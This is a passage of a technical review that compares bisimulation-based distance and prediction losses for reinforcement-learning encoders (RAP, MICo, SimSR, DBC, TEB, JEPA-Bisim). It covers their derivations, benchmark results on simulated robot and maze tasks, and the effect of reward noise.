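Chen and Pan propose the RAP distance (for "reducing approximation gap") to get back to the difference of means. By the identity above, subtracting both variances from the average squared difference leaves the squared difference of means. Taking the square root of a sampled value would introduce a new bias, so they rearrange the equation for the distance d(s,t) first. Write d′ for the distance between the next states. Then

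(d(s,t) − γd′)² = E(r₁ − r₂)² − Var(r₁) − Var(r₂).

The loss is the squared difference between the two sides for a sampled pair. A second network estimates the variances by predicting a Gaussian distribution for the reward in each state, and the loss uses that distribution's standard deviation.

With correct variances, the right-hand side for two copies of t is 0 − 2 = −2 or 4 − 2 = 2, with mean 0. For s and t it is always 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. The following table compares the reward gaps that the various methods aim at:

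| Reward gap | s and its copy | t and its copy | s and t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance between reward distributions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average sampled difference (DBC, *MICo*) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same after subtracting self-distances | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Sampled square minus variances (RAP) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction depends on the accuracy of the estimated variances. If the network estimates the standard deviation of t as 0.9 instead of 1, a squared gap of 2 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38 remains, and its square root is a gap of 0.62. Small errors have large effects because of the square root. The network also predicts the mean reward, so a simpler loss could use the difference between two predicted means.

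Like the on-policy metric, RAP treats m as equal to s and t. This is because RAP estimates a single variance for each state, which removes the variation due to the policy's actions along with the noise.

RAP compares expected next states, not their distributions, so its distance can fail to bound the difference in values when transitions are random, although Chen and Pan state that the bound holds. The states p and q from the earlier example have the same expected next state, so the RAP distance between them is 0, but their values are 1.8 and 4.5.

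RAP also borrows *MICo*'s formula for the distance between representations, with a weight of only 0.00001 on the angle between them, so the angle adds at most about 0.00003. The distance between two states is therefore almost exactly the average of their self-distances, and two states with small self-distances must also be close to each other. As a result, the trained distance can only roughly approximate the RAP distance.

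RAP nevertheless did well in experiments with image inputs:

- **DeepMind Control Suite:** With natural videos in the background, RAP beat DBC and *MICo* on all four simulated robot tasks. It learned much faster than DrQ, a method based on random changes to the images, on three of them. With plain backgrounds, its results were similar to DrQ's.
- **Robosuite:** This benchmark has robot arms under changing colours, lighting and camera positions. At opening a door, RAP scored 102 and the next best method, DrQ, scored 15. At a task that needs two arms to insert a peg, RAP scored 307 and DBC, in second place, 220.
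- **CARLA:** In this driving simulator, RAP scored about as well as DrQ and better than DBC and *MICo*.

RAP treats both next states and rewards differently from DBC and *MICo*, so these comparisons do not show how much of the gain comes from subtracting the variance. The tasks also do not add noise to the rewards, although the correction should matter most when rewards are noisy.

### A case for the larger gap

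*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* starts from the same inequality as Chen and Pan and draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that the average absolute difference is the better definition of the reward gap and that the difference of means is imprecise. Its reasoning is that the larger gap distinguishes more states. Its example has three states, and the policy π picks each listed action with equal probability:

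| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a₀ | 0 | s₁ |
| s₁ | a₁ | 1 | s₃ |
| s₂ | a₀ | 0 | s₂ |
| s₂ | a₂ | 1 | s₃ |
| s₃ | a₀ | ½ | s₃ |

The average reward is ½ in every state, so all on-policy distances are 0. But the paper argues that s₁ and s₂ should not be equivalent because π acts differently in them.

Its proposed distance U averages |r(s,a) − r(t,b)| over the actions a and b that π takes in the two states, and adds γ times the average distance between the next states. The distance from s₃ to itself is 0. From s₁ to s₃, the reward gap is ½ for either action in s₁, so U(s₁,s₃) = ½ + (γ/2)U(s₁,s₃), which gives 1/(2−γ). The distance from s₂ to s₃ is the same. For s₁ and s₂, the four combinations of actions have gaps of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so

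U(s₁,s₂) = ½ + (γ/4)[U(s₁,s₂) + U(s₁,s₃) + U(s₃,s₂)].

The solution is 4/((2−γ)(4−γ)), or 1.17 at γ = 0.9. (The paper gives half of this, because its calculation uses a reward of ½ for a₁ and a₂ where its description has 1.)

The distance of 1.17 does not show that U distinguishes s₁ from s₂, because the distance from s₁ to itself satisfies the same equation and is also 1.17. U is positive here because the rewards vary under π, and subtracting self-distances reduces the distance between s₁ and s₂ to 0. A larger distance helps to distinguish states only if it is larger between different states than between identical ones.

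The objection to the on-policy metric is still partly valid. If an encoder merges s₁ and s₂, the policy must use the same action probabilities in both, although the best action is a₁ in one and a₂ in the other. Merging s₃ with them is also wrong, because the optimal value is 5.5 in s₁ and s₂ but 5 in s₃. The original metric of Ferns and colleagues avoids both problems by comparing the states action by action.

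The paper's second proposal goes in this direction. It defines a distance between state-action pairs,

G((s,a),(t,b)) = |r(s,a) − r(t,b)| + γE[U(s′,t′)],

and trains an extra network that encodes the action together with φ(s). The reward in this formula is a fixed number for each state and action. For random rewards, r̄ can take its place, because the paper's objection concerns the policy's choice of action and not noise in the reward. In practice, its loss compares sampled rewards, so two copies of t are still 1 apart.

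The experiments add the revised losses to DrQ-v2, a successor of DrQ, on nine image-based tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They modify two earlier losses, *MICo* and SimSR, which measures distance by the angle between representations alone. These are the returns after a million steps, averaged here over the nine tasks:

| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 alone | 401 |
| With *MICo* | 298 |
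| With revised *MICo* | 527 |
| With SimSR | 311 |
| With revised SimSR | 513 |
| TACO | 560 |

TACO is an agent that adds contrastive and reward-prediction losses. The scores with distance losses come from three runs per task, and the other scores come from six runs in another paper. The original losses made DrQ-v2 worse on seven of the nine tasks, while revised MICo improved it on eight and revised SimSR improved it on all nine. On three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, agents trained with the revised losses also learned faster and reached higher success rates than those trained with the original losses.

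At least for *MICo*, these gains cannot come from the new definition of the reward gap, because the original loss already used |r₁ − r₂|. The revised loss differs in the state-action network and in the weights of its two terms. It multiplies the reward gap by 1 − c and the next-state distance by c, where c starts at 0.5 and changes during training. Removing either component usually lowered returns in tests on three tasks. The results support keeping actions separate and adjusting the weights, but they do not show whether E|r₁ − r₂| is better than the difference of means.

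### Collapse when rewards are rare

Differences between sampled rewards keep representations apart whenever rewards vary. When almost all rewards are 0, no choice of reward difference in the loss keeps them apart, and the encoder can collapse as Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong predicted.

They also calculate how far the collapse goes on average. If transitions are deterministic, the distance between two states is their reward gap plus γ times the distance between their next states. When the two states are drawn independently from the policy's long-run state distribution, their next states have the same distribution, so the average distance D satisfies D = G + γD, where G is the average reward gap. Hence D = G/(1−γ). If 1% of the visited states give a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, G is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02. At γ = 0.9, the average distance is then about 0.2, while the largest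 possible distance is 10. During training on a version of Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole, the measured ratio of D to G was close to the predicted 1/(1−γ).

The learned distances can also grow without limit. DBC takes its targets from a learned transition model, which can predict representations further apart than any real ones, and each target depends on earlier predictions. In Cartpole with rare rewards, DBC's representations did grow this way, and its performance broke down. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent this by limiting the length of every representation to half the largest possible distance. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 5.

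To counter collapse, they add two sources of information that do not depend on the task's reward. One is a curiosity bonus, an extra reward that is larger when the model predicts the next representation badly. The bonus varies between states, which increases the reward gap, and it shrinks as the model improves. The other is an auxiliary loss for predicting the action from the representations before and after it. A constant encoder does badly at this prediction. Background details that the agent cannot influence do not help predict the action, so the loss does not encourage the encoder to keep them.

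They tested this in Cartpole with rewards only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. Plain SAC learned the task, but failed when they added random numbers to the state as a distraction. DBC struggled in both cases. DBC with the length limit and the curiosity bonus learned despite the distraction. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, no agent succeeded without the bonus, and DBC with the bonus was unstable until they added the length limit. In a task that required balancing a pole using camera images, with rare rewards and videos in the background, DBC made no progress, while the modified version learned.

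### Adding variance on purpose

In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prevent collapse by using the variance that Chen and Pan subtract. Their method, TEB, trains a network to predict a Gaussian reward distribution for each state and action. It draws one reward from these distributions for each of the two states being compared and uses the average absolute difference between the draws as the reward gap.

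The reward gap is now positive even if every observed reward is 0. Suppose the predictions for two states both have mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The difference between two independent draws is Gaussian with variance 2σ², and its average absolute value is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. The paper's Theorem 3.3 concludes that in a region without rewards, the average distance between two states is above 0 and at most 1.13σ/(1−γ). (It calls this average the "expected diameter", though a diameter normally means the largest distance.)

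The theorem rules out a distance of exactly 0, but the distance it guarantees can be tiny. TEB limits σ to between 0.0001 and 1, and in a region where all rewards are 0, training pushes σ towards the lower limit. With TEB's setting of γ = 0.97 for robot tasks, the average distance is then at most 0.004, whereas a lasting reward difference of 1 between two states gives a distance of 33. Liang and colleagues expect the effect to matter most early in training, when σ is still large.

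A large σ pushes equivalent states apart, as the sampled rewards do in DBC. With σ = 1, two states with equal mean rewards have a reward gap of 1.13, even if one is a copy of the other, and two states whose means differ by 1 have a gap of 1.40. Most of the gap is therefore unrelated to any difference between the states. The added variance keeps the representations from all shrinking to a single point, but does not indicate which ones belong together.

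Liang and colleagues also prove that their distance bounds the difference between the values of two states. The proof assumes that the mean of the predicted distribution is the expected reward. In training, however, the network predicts the discounted sum of rewards over several steps, whose mean generally differs from the expected reward, so the proof does not cover this case. Predicting the sum may help when rewards are rare, because states shortly before a reward also get a positive prediction.

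The same distance also gives the agent an exploration bonus based on how far each state is from the batch average. On six Meta-World tasks with rare rewards and image inputs, TEB's best success rates averaged 94%, compared with 72% for RAP and 71% for ICM, an exploration method based on prediction errors. The gap was largest in a task that requires pushing an object backwards, where TEB reached 98%, RAP 65% and ICM 0%. All three reached about 97% in box closing. Each result comes from three runs.

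In another experiment, TEB covered more area in seven mazes than ten other exploration methods did. In one maze, it visited 87% of the area, compared with 71% for the next best method. TEB received the agent's position directly in these mazes, so it trained no encoder and the result concerns only the exploration bonus.

The most relevant comparison removes the exploration bonus and changes only whether the reward gap is computed from predicted or observed rewards. The agent did clearly better with predicted rewards on two of three Meta-World tasks. The predictions both add variance and cover several steps, so the comparison does not show which of these changes helped. A version that used the difference between the predicted means would keep the multi-step predictions and leave out the variance.

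## Benchmark tests of the learned representations, 2021 to 2026

A new agent usually differs from older ones in several ways, so a higher score does not show which part of its loss is responsible. A few studies have varied the losses more carefully or measured the representations directly. They use simulated robots, grid worlds and mazes, often with distractions such as random numbers or changing backgrounds. None adds noise to the rewards, so they can show whether prediction and distance losses help an agent, but not whether those losses should match reward distributions or only their means.

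### Predicting only the next representation

Ni and colleagues tested the simple algorithm that follows from their Theorem 2, a standard agent whose only auxiliary loss is next-representation prediction (ZP).

Ni and colleagues first tested on MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots. They started from ALM(3), one of the best agents on this benchmark, which trains its encoder with a reward model and looks three steps ahead when it improves its policy. They removed both parts and trained the policy with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The simpler agent ran 50% faster. After 500,000 steps, averaged over 12 runs, it did better than ALM(3) on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and about as well on Ant. ALM(3) did better on Humanoid, where each observation has 376 numbers, compared with 17 for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Ni and colleagues attributed this to the way ALM(3) improves its policy, not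 to its representations. Because the two agents differ in both reward prediction and policy improvement, the comparison does not isolate the effect of predicting rewards.

Ni and colleagues then added between 16 and 256 random numbers, called distractors, to each observation and redrew them at every step. The agent that predicted its next representation performed much better than one that predicted the next observation and therefore had to model the distractors too. TD3 without an auxiliary loss did worse than both, which surprised the researchers because it does not have to predict the distractors. On Ant, every method did badly with 128 distractors.

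Squared error, which fits only the mean of the next representation, worked as well as or better than losses that model its whole distribution. This agrees with the theory, because the robots themselves move almost deterministically and the encoder can drop the random numbers.

The third benchmark was 20 tasks from MiniGrid, in which an agent explores a grid world and sees only 7 × 7 cells at a time. The only reward comes on completing the task, and it is larger if the agent finishes sooner. The base agent was R2D2, which learns action values with a recurrent network. Ni and colleagues compared five versions, with nine runs per task:

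| Version | What trains the encoder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | value loss | worse than adding ZP |
| ZP | value loss and next representation | clearly better than R2D2 |
| RP + ZP | reward and next representation | clearly worse than ZP |
| OP | value loss and next observation | best overall |
| RP + OP | reward and next observation | no better than OP |

Predicting the next observation worked best here because the observations are small and free of distractions.

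The agent with ZP and a value loss did well without predicting rewards, as Theorem 2 suggests it could. The versions that predict rewards scored lower, but this does not show that reward prediction is harmful, because they also stop the value loss from training the encoder. When rewards are this rare, a reward loss on its own gives the encoder very little to learn from. Training the encoder with all three losses would have separated the two effects.

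### Five distance losses side by side

The largest comparison is *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, which covers DBC, MICo, RAP, SimSR and "DBC-normed", a version of DBC with the length limit of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong but without their curiosity bonus and action prediction. Its two baselines without a distance loss are plain SAC, on which all the agents build, and a version of DeepMDP that adds reward and next-representation prediction to SAC.

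The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite. In 20 of them the agent receives the robot's state as a list of numbers, and in 14 it receives images. Combining tasks with distractions gives 370 configurations:

- 200 add random numbers to the state, varying either how many there are or how widely they spread.
- 30 also multiply the state and the random numbers by a random matrix, so that every input mixes the two.
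- 84 change the image background, which covers between 93% and almost 100% of the pixels. The backgrounds include photographs, videos and random pixels.
- 56 use backgrounds at test time that the agent did not see in training.

Each state-based configuration has 12 runs, and each image-based one has 5. The following table averages the published scores over all tasks in four of the settings, after about two million steps. The highest possible score is 1,000. In the first two columns, the agent receives 32 random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 8.

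| Agent | State, weak noise | State, strong noise | Images, plain background | Images, colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 683 | 502 | 675 | 597 |
| DeepMDP | 664 | 506 | 699 | 623 |
| DBC | 429 | 304 | 513 | 444 |
| DBC-normed | 658 | 642 | 692 | 543 |
| MICo | 618 | 552 | 707 | 675 |
| RAP | 572 | 469 | 801 | 706 |
| SimSR | 834 | 843 | 675 | 625 |

SimSR scored far higher than the other methods on the state-based tasks, and its scores did not fall as the noise grew, although it had originally been tested only on images. RAP led on images but did poorly on state-based tasks. DBC, the usual baseline in papers on distance losses, came last in every column, so beating it is weak evidence that a method is good. With weak noise, only SimSR did better than plain SAC.

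The ranking on images is less certain than it looks. With colour photographs, RAP's lead over MICo comes entirely from one task, in which a robot arm has to reach a target and RAP scored 942 to MICo's 229. Without this task, MICo would lead by 709 to 688. With only five runs, the confidence intervals on many image tasks are several hundred points wide.

RAP's lead on images is also poor evidence for its distance, which subtracts the variance of the rewards. The study took its settings for RAP from RAP's released code, which gives the angle between representations a weight of 0.000001, even smaller than in Chen and Pan's paper. According to the study, this "almost disables metric learning". RAP also used different learning rates and a larger representation than the other agents.

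The study also found that grey background videos, the standard test in earlier papers, were hardly more difficult for SAC and DeepMDP than a plain background. Random pixels were the hardest background. When the test backgrounds were new, all the agents struggled with photographs, probably because an encoder learns little about what it can ignore from a single fixed photograph.

### What explains SimSR's lead

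SimSR differs from the other methods in its distance, in predicting the next representation, and in rescaling every representation to length 1. To separate the effects of these differences, the study used six state-based tasks of varying difficulty with strong noise.

Removing the next-representation loss from a simplified SimSR, while leaving its distance loss unchanged, cost it much of its performance. The study then gave every agent layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each representation so that its numbers have a standard mean and spread before a learned adjustment. These are the average scores over the six tasks:

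| Agent | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

Normalisation more than doubled DeepMDP's score and brought it level with SimSR, though DeepMDP has no distance loss. SimSR gained nothing from layer normalisation, presumably because it already normalises its representations. Most of SimSR's advantage on these tasks therefore seems to come from normalisation and next-representation prediction.

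Computing distance losses also slows training. With image inputs, a training update took 1.44 times as long for DeepMDP as for SAC, 1.53 times as long for MICo and 2.2 times as long for RAP.

### Measuring what the encoder ignores

Returns measure the whole agent, so the study also measured how well each encoder filters out distractions. For a given observation, let P be the average distance between its representation and those of observations that show the same situation with different noise. Let N be the average distance to the representations of randomly drawn observations. The denoising factor is

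DF = (N − P)/(N + P).

If P is 1 and N is 3, the factor is 0.5. The factor is 1 for an encoder that ignores the noise completely (P = 0) and 0 for one that places noisy copies as far apart as unrelated situations.

A representation can have a factor of 1 and still not be good enough for the task. An encoder that ignores the noise but divides all states into just two groups has P = 0 and N above 0, so its factor is 1 even if states in the same group have very different values.

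The factor also depends on which situations the agent visits, and these differ between agents. The study therefore introduced an "isolated" setting, in which a SAC agent collects the data for every method. A second encoder learns from these data using only the distance loss and does not influence the agent. The study used this setting on the six state-based tasks and also trained isolated encoders with prediction losses for comparison.

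The distance losses taught the encoder to ignore some of the noise, but next-representation prediction alone did better. Adding a distance loss to next-representation prediction generally did not help further, and adding reward prediction helped only a little. MICo had a low factor, as expected, because its distance between a state and its copy can be positive.

On-policy distances can also separate two images of the same state, which is a weakness even when rewards and transitions are exact. Suppose that going left gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while going right gives nothing now and 1/γ at the next step. Both have a discounted return of 1, so an optimal policy may go left when the background is green and right when it is red. At γ = 0.9, the on-policy distance between a green and a red image of this state is then |1 − 0| + 0.9 × |0 − 1.11| = 2. The original metric of Ferns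 and colleagues compares the images action by action and gives 0. An encoder trained on the on-policy distance would have to keep the background colour because the policy depends on it.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset without trying out actions of its own. In earlier comparisons, encoders pretrained with bisimulation losses had done worse than encoders pretrained in other ways, even though distance losses look well suited to this setting because the policy that produced the data and its on-policy metric do not change. Zang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the worse results to missing transitions and badly scaled rewards.

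The target of a distance loss depends on the distance between the two next states. If the data contain no transitions out of those next states, nothing determines how far apart they should be. Suppose two recorded transitions both give a reward of 0, the data contain nothing after them, and all later rewards would also be 0. The true distance between the two starting states is then 0, but with γ = 0.9 an encoder can place them 9 apart and their next states 10 apart, and the loss is still 0. An agent that is still collecting data would eventually visit the next states and correct the error.

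Zang and colleagues respond with an asymmetric squared error, which weights an error by τ if the target is above the current distance and by 1 − τ if it is below. With τ = 0.5 this is the ordinary squared error, and a larger τ moves the learned distance towards the largest targets. They prove that in deterministic problems, as τ approaches 1, the distance approaches a maximum over pairs of actions that occur in the data, so it no longer relies on state pairs that the data do not cover. In their main experiments they used τ = 0.6 for SimSR and 0.7 for MICo.

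Their analysis assumes a fixed reward for each state and action. With random rewards, the asymmetry would increase the error from comparing samples. For two copies of state t in the running example, the correct distance is 0, but minimizing the ordinary squared error gives 1, and minimizing the asymmetric one gives 2τ, which is 1.4 at the value of τ used for MICo.

The second problem is that bisimulation distances can be too large for SimSR to represent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, these distances can be as large as 100, but SimSR's distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two representations, cannot exceed 2. Zang and colleagues rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward gap by 1 − γ, which keeps all distances at or below 1. Without this change, SimSR's representations used fewer and fewer dimensions during training on one of the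 robot datasets.

At the smaller scale, the same error in the learned distance corresponds to a larger error in value. Their bound on the value error is the distance error divided by the product of the reward gap's weight and 1 − γ. With a weight of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, a distance error of 0.01 allows a value error of 100, which is as large as any value can be.

"Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning" (2023) tested reward scaling and an asymmetric loss on 12 D4RL datasets of recorded robot movements, with ten runs each. Each run pretrained an encoder, froze it and then trained a policy on its output with TD3BC, an offline version of TD3. SimSR without reward scaling failed on almost every dataset. With scaling, it did about as well as TD3BC without a pretrained encoder, and the asymmetric loss improved it further. The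 asymmetric loss also helped MICo, but reward scaling could hurt MICo because its distance has no upper limit.

They also used eight datasets with camera images, doing three runs each. The table shows average scores over these datasets. Of the four other methods, HOMER, which learns representations without a distance loss, scored best.

| Method | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| MICo | 339 | 406 |
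| SimSR | 438 | 512 |
| HOMER | 446 | |

The revised SimSR scored higher overall than the other methods, but on some datasets it scored much lower than another method. On the expert data for a walking robot, for example, it scored 580 and ICM scored 850. The paper's printed total for the revised SimSR is slightly lower than the sum of its eight scores.

### A distance loss without rewards

*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) leaves rewards out of the distance loss. It starts from DINO-WM, a model that predicts how an agent's actions change image features. The features come from DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large image collection. DINO-WM plans by searching for actions that bring its predicted features close to those of a goal image, so planning does not use rewards either. DINO-WM often fails when the background changes, because the features describe the background as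 well as the objects.

Toso and colleagues add a small encoder that compresses each image patch from 384 numbers to 32. Its distance loss pushes the distance between two representations towards γ times the distance between their predicted next representations.

To support dropping the reward term, they attached a reward predictor in PointMaze, where the agent pushes a ball through a maze. The predictor's loss fell to near zero early in training and stayed there. They conclude that rewards add little to what the encoder learns from transitions in this navigation task. This is weak support for the general claim, because a reward loss near zero can mean either that the representation already determines the reward or that almost all the rewards in the data are the same.

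Dropping the reward term also leaves the distance loss unable to keep states apart. If D is the largest distance between any two states, the equation without rewards implies D ≤ γD, so D is 0 and all states count as equivalent, as in an MDP without rewards. *JEPA-Bisim* therefore relies on its other losses to keep states apart. One of them requires the representations to vary by a minimum amount, but exempts the direction in which they vary most, because in these features that direction mostly describes the background.

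The method made planning more robust. In PointMaze, it succeeded in 78% of 50 trials with the original background, compared with 80% for DINO-WM. Under five changes to the background or moving distractors, DINO-WM's success rate fell by an average of 21.5% relative to its original rate, while the new method's rose by 3.1%. When DINO-WM was trained on randomly varied backgrounds, its success rate fell by 7.8%.

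In the second task, PushT, the agent has to push a T-shaped block into place. With only 1,000 training samples and the original background, DINO-WM succeeded in 48% of trials and the new method in 36%. With changed backgrounds, DINO-WM succeeded in about 25% and the new method in about 33%. These experiments show that an encoder can learn to ignore backgrounds without reward information when the agent plans towards a goal image. They did not include tasks where two situations look and behave alike but give different rewards.

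### Rewards without noise

The rewards in these benchmarks are fixed functions of the state and action. For the simulated robots, the simulator calculates rewards from quantities such as position, speed and effort. The MiniGrid reward also depends on how long the agent has taken, but the full history determines that. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* explicitly defines the problem so that distractions do not affect the reward, and the random numbers affect only the observations.

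When rewards are deterministic, matching reward distributions and matching expected rewards merge the same states, so these benchmarks cannot show which is better. Training with a squared-error reward loss may still go differently from training with a loss that fits the full distribution, but both require the encoder to keep the same information.

Sampled rewards still vary in these experiments, but only because the actions vary, as in state m of the running example. SAC chooses its actions at random, and its memory also holds actions from earlier versions of the policy.

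Romoff and colleagues added noise to the rewards in their Atari experiments, but they used neither a loss for predicting the next representation nor a distance loss. They measured scores but did not examine which states the encoder merged.

A direct test could add reward noise to the distractions already in these benchmarks. For example, the environment could leave the reward unchanged when the background is green and add or subtract 1 at random when it is red. Two images of the same situation with different backgrounds would then have the same expected reward but different reward distributions, like s and t. Training an encoder to predict the whole reward distribution, or to match differences between sampled rewards, would encourage it to keep the colour, while training it with squared-error prediction would not. The denoising factor would show whether the encoder keeps the colour, and the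 returns would show whether keeping it does any harm.
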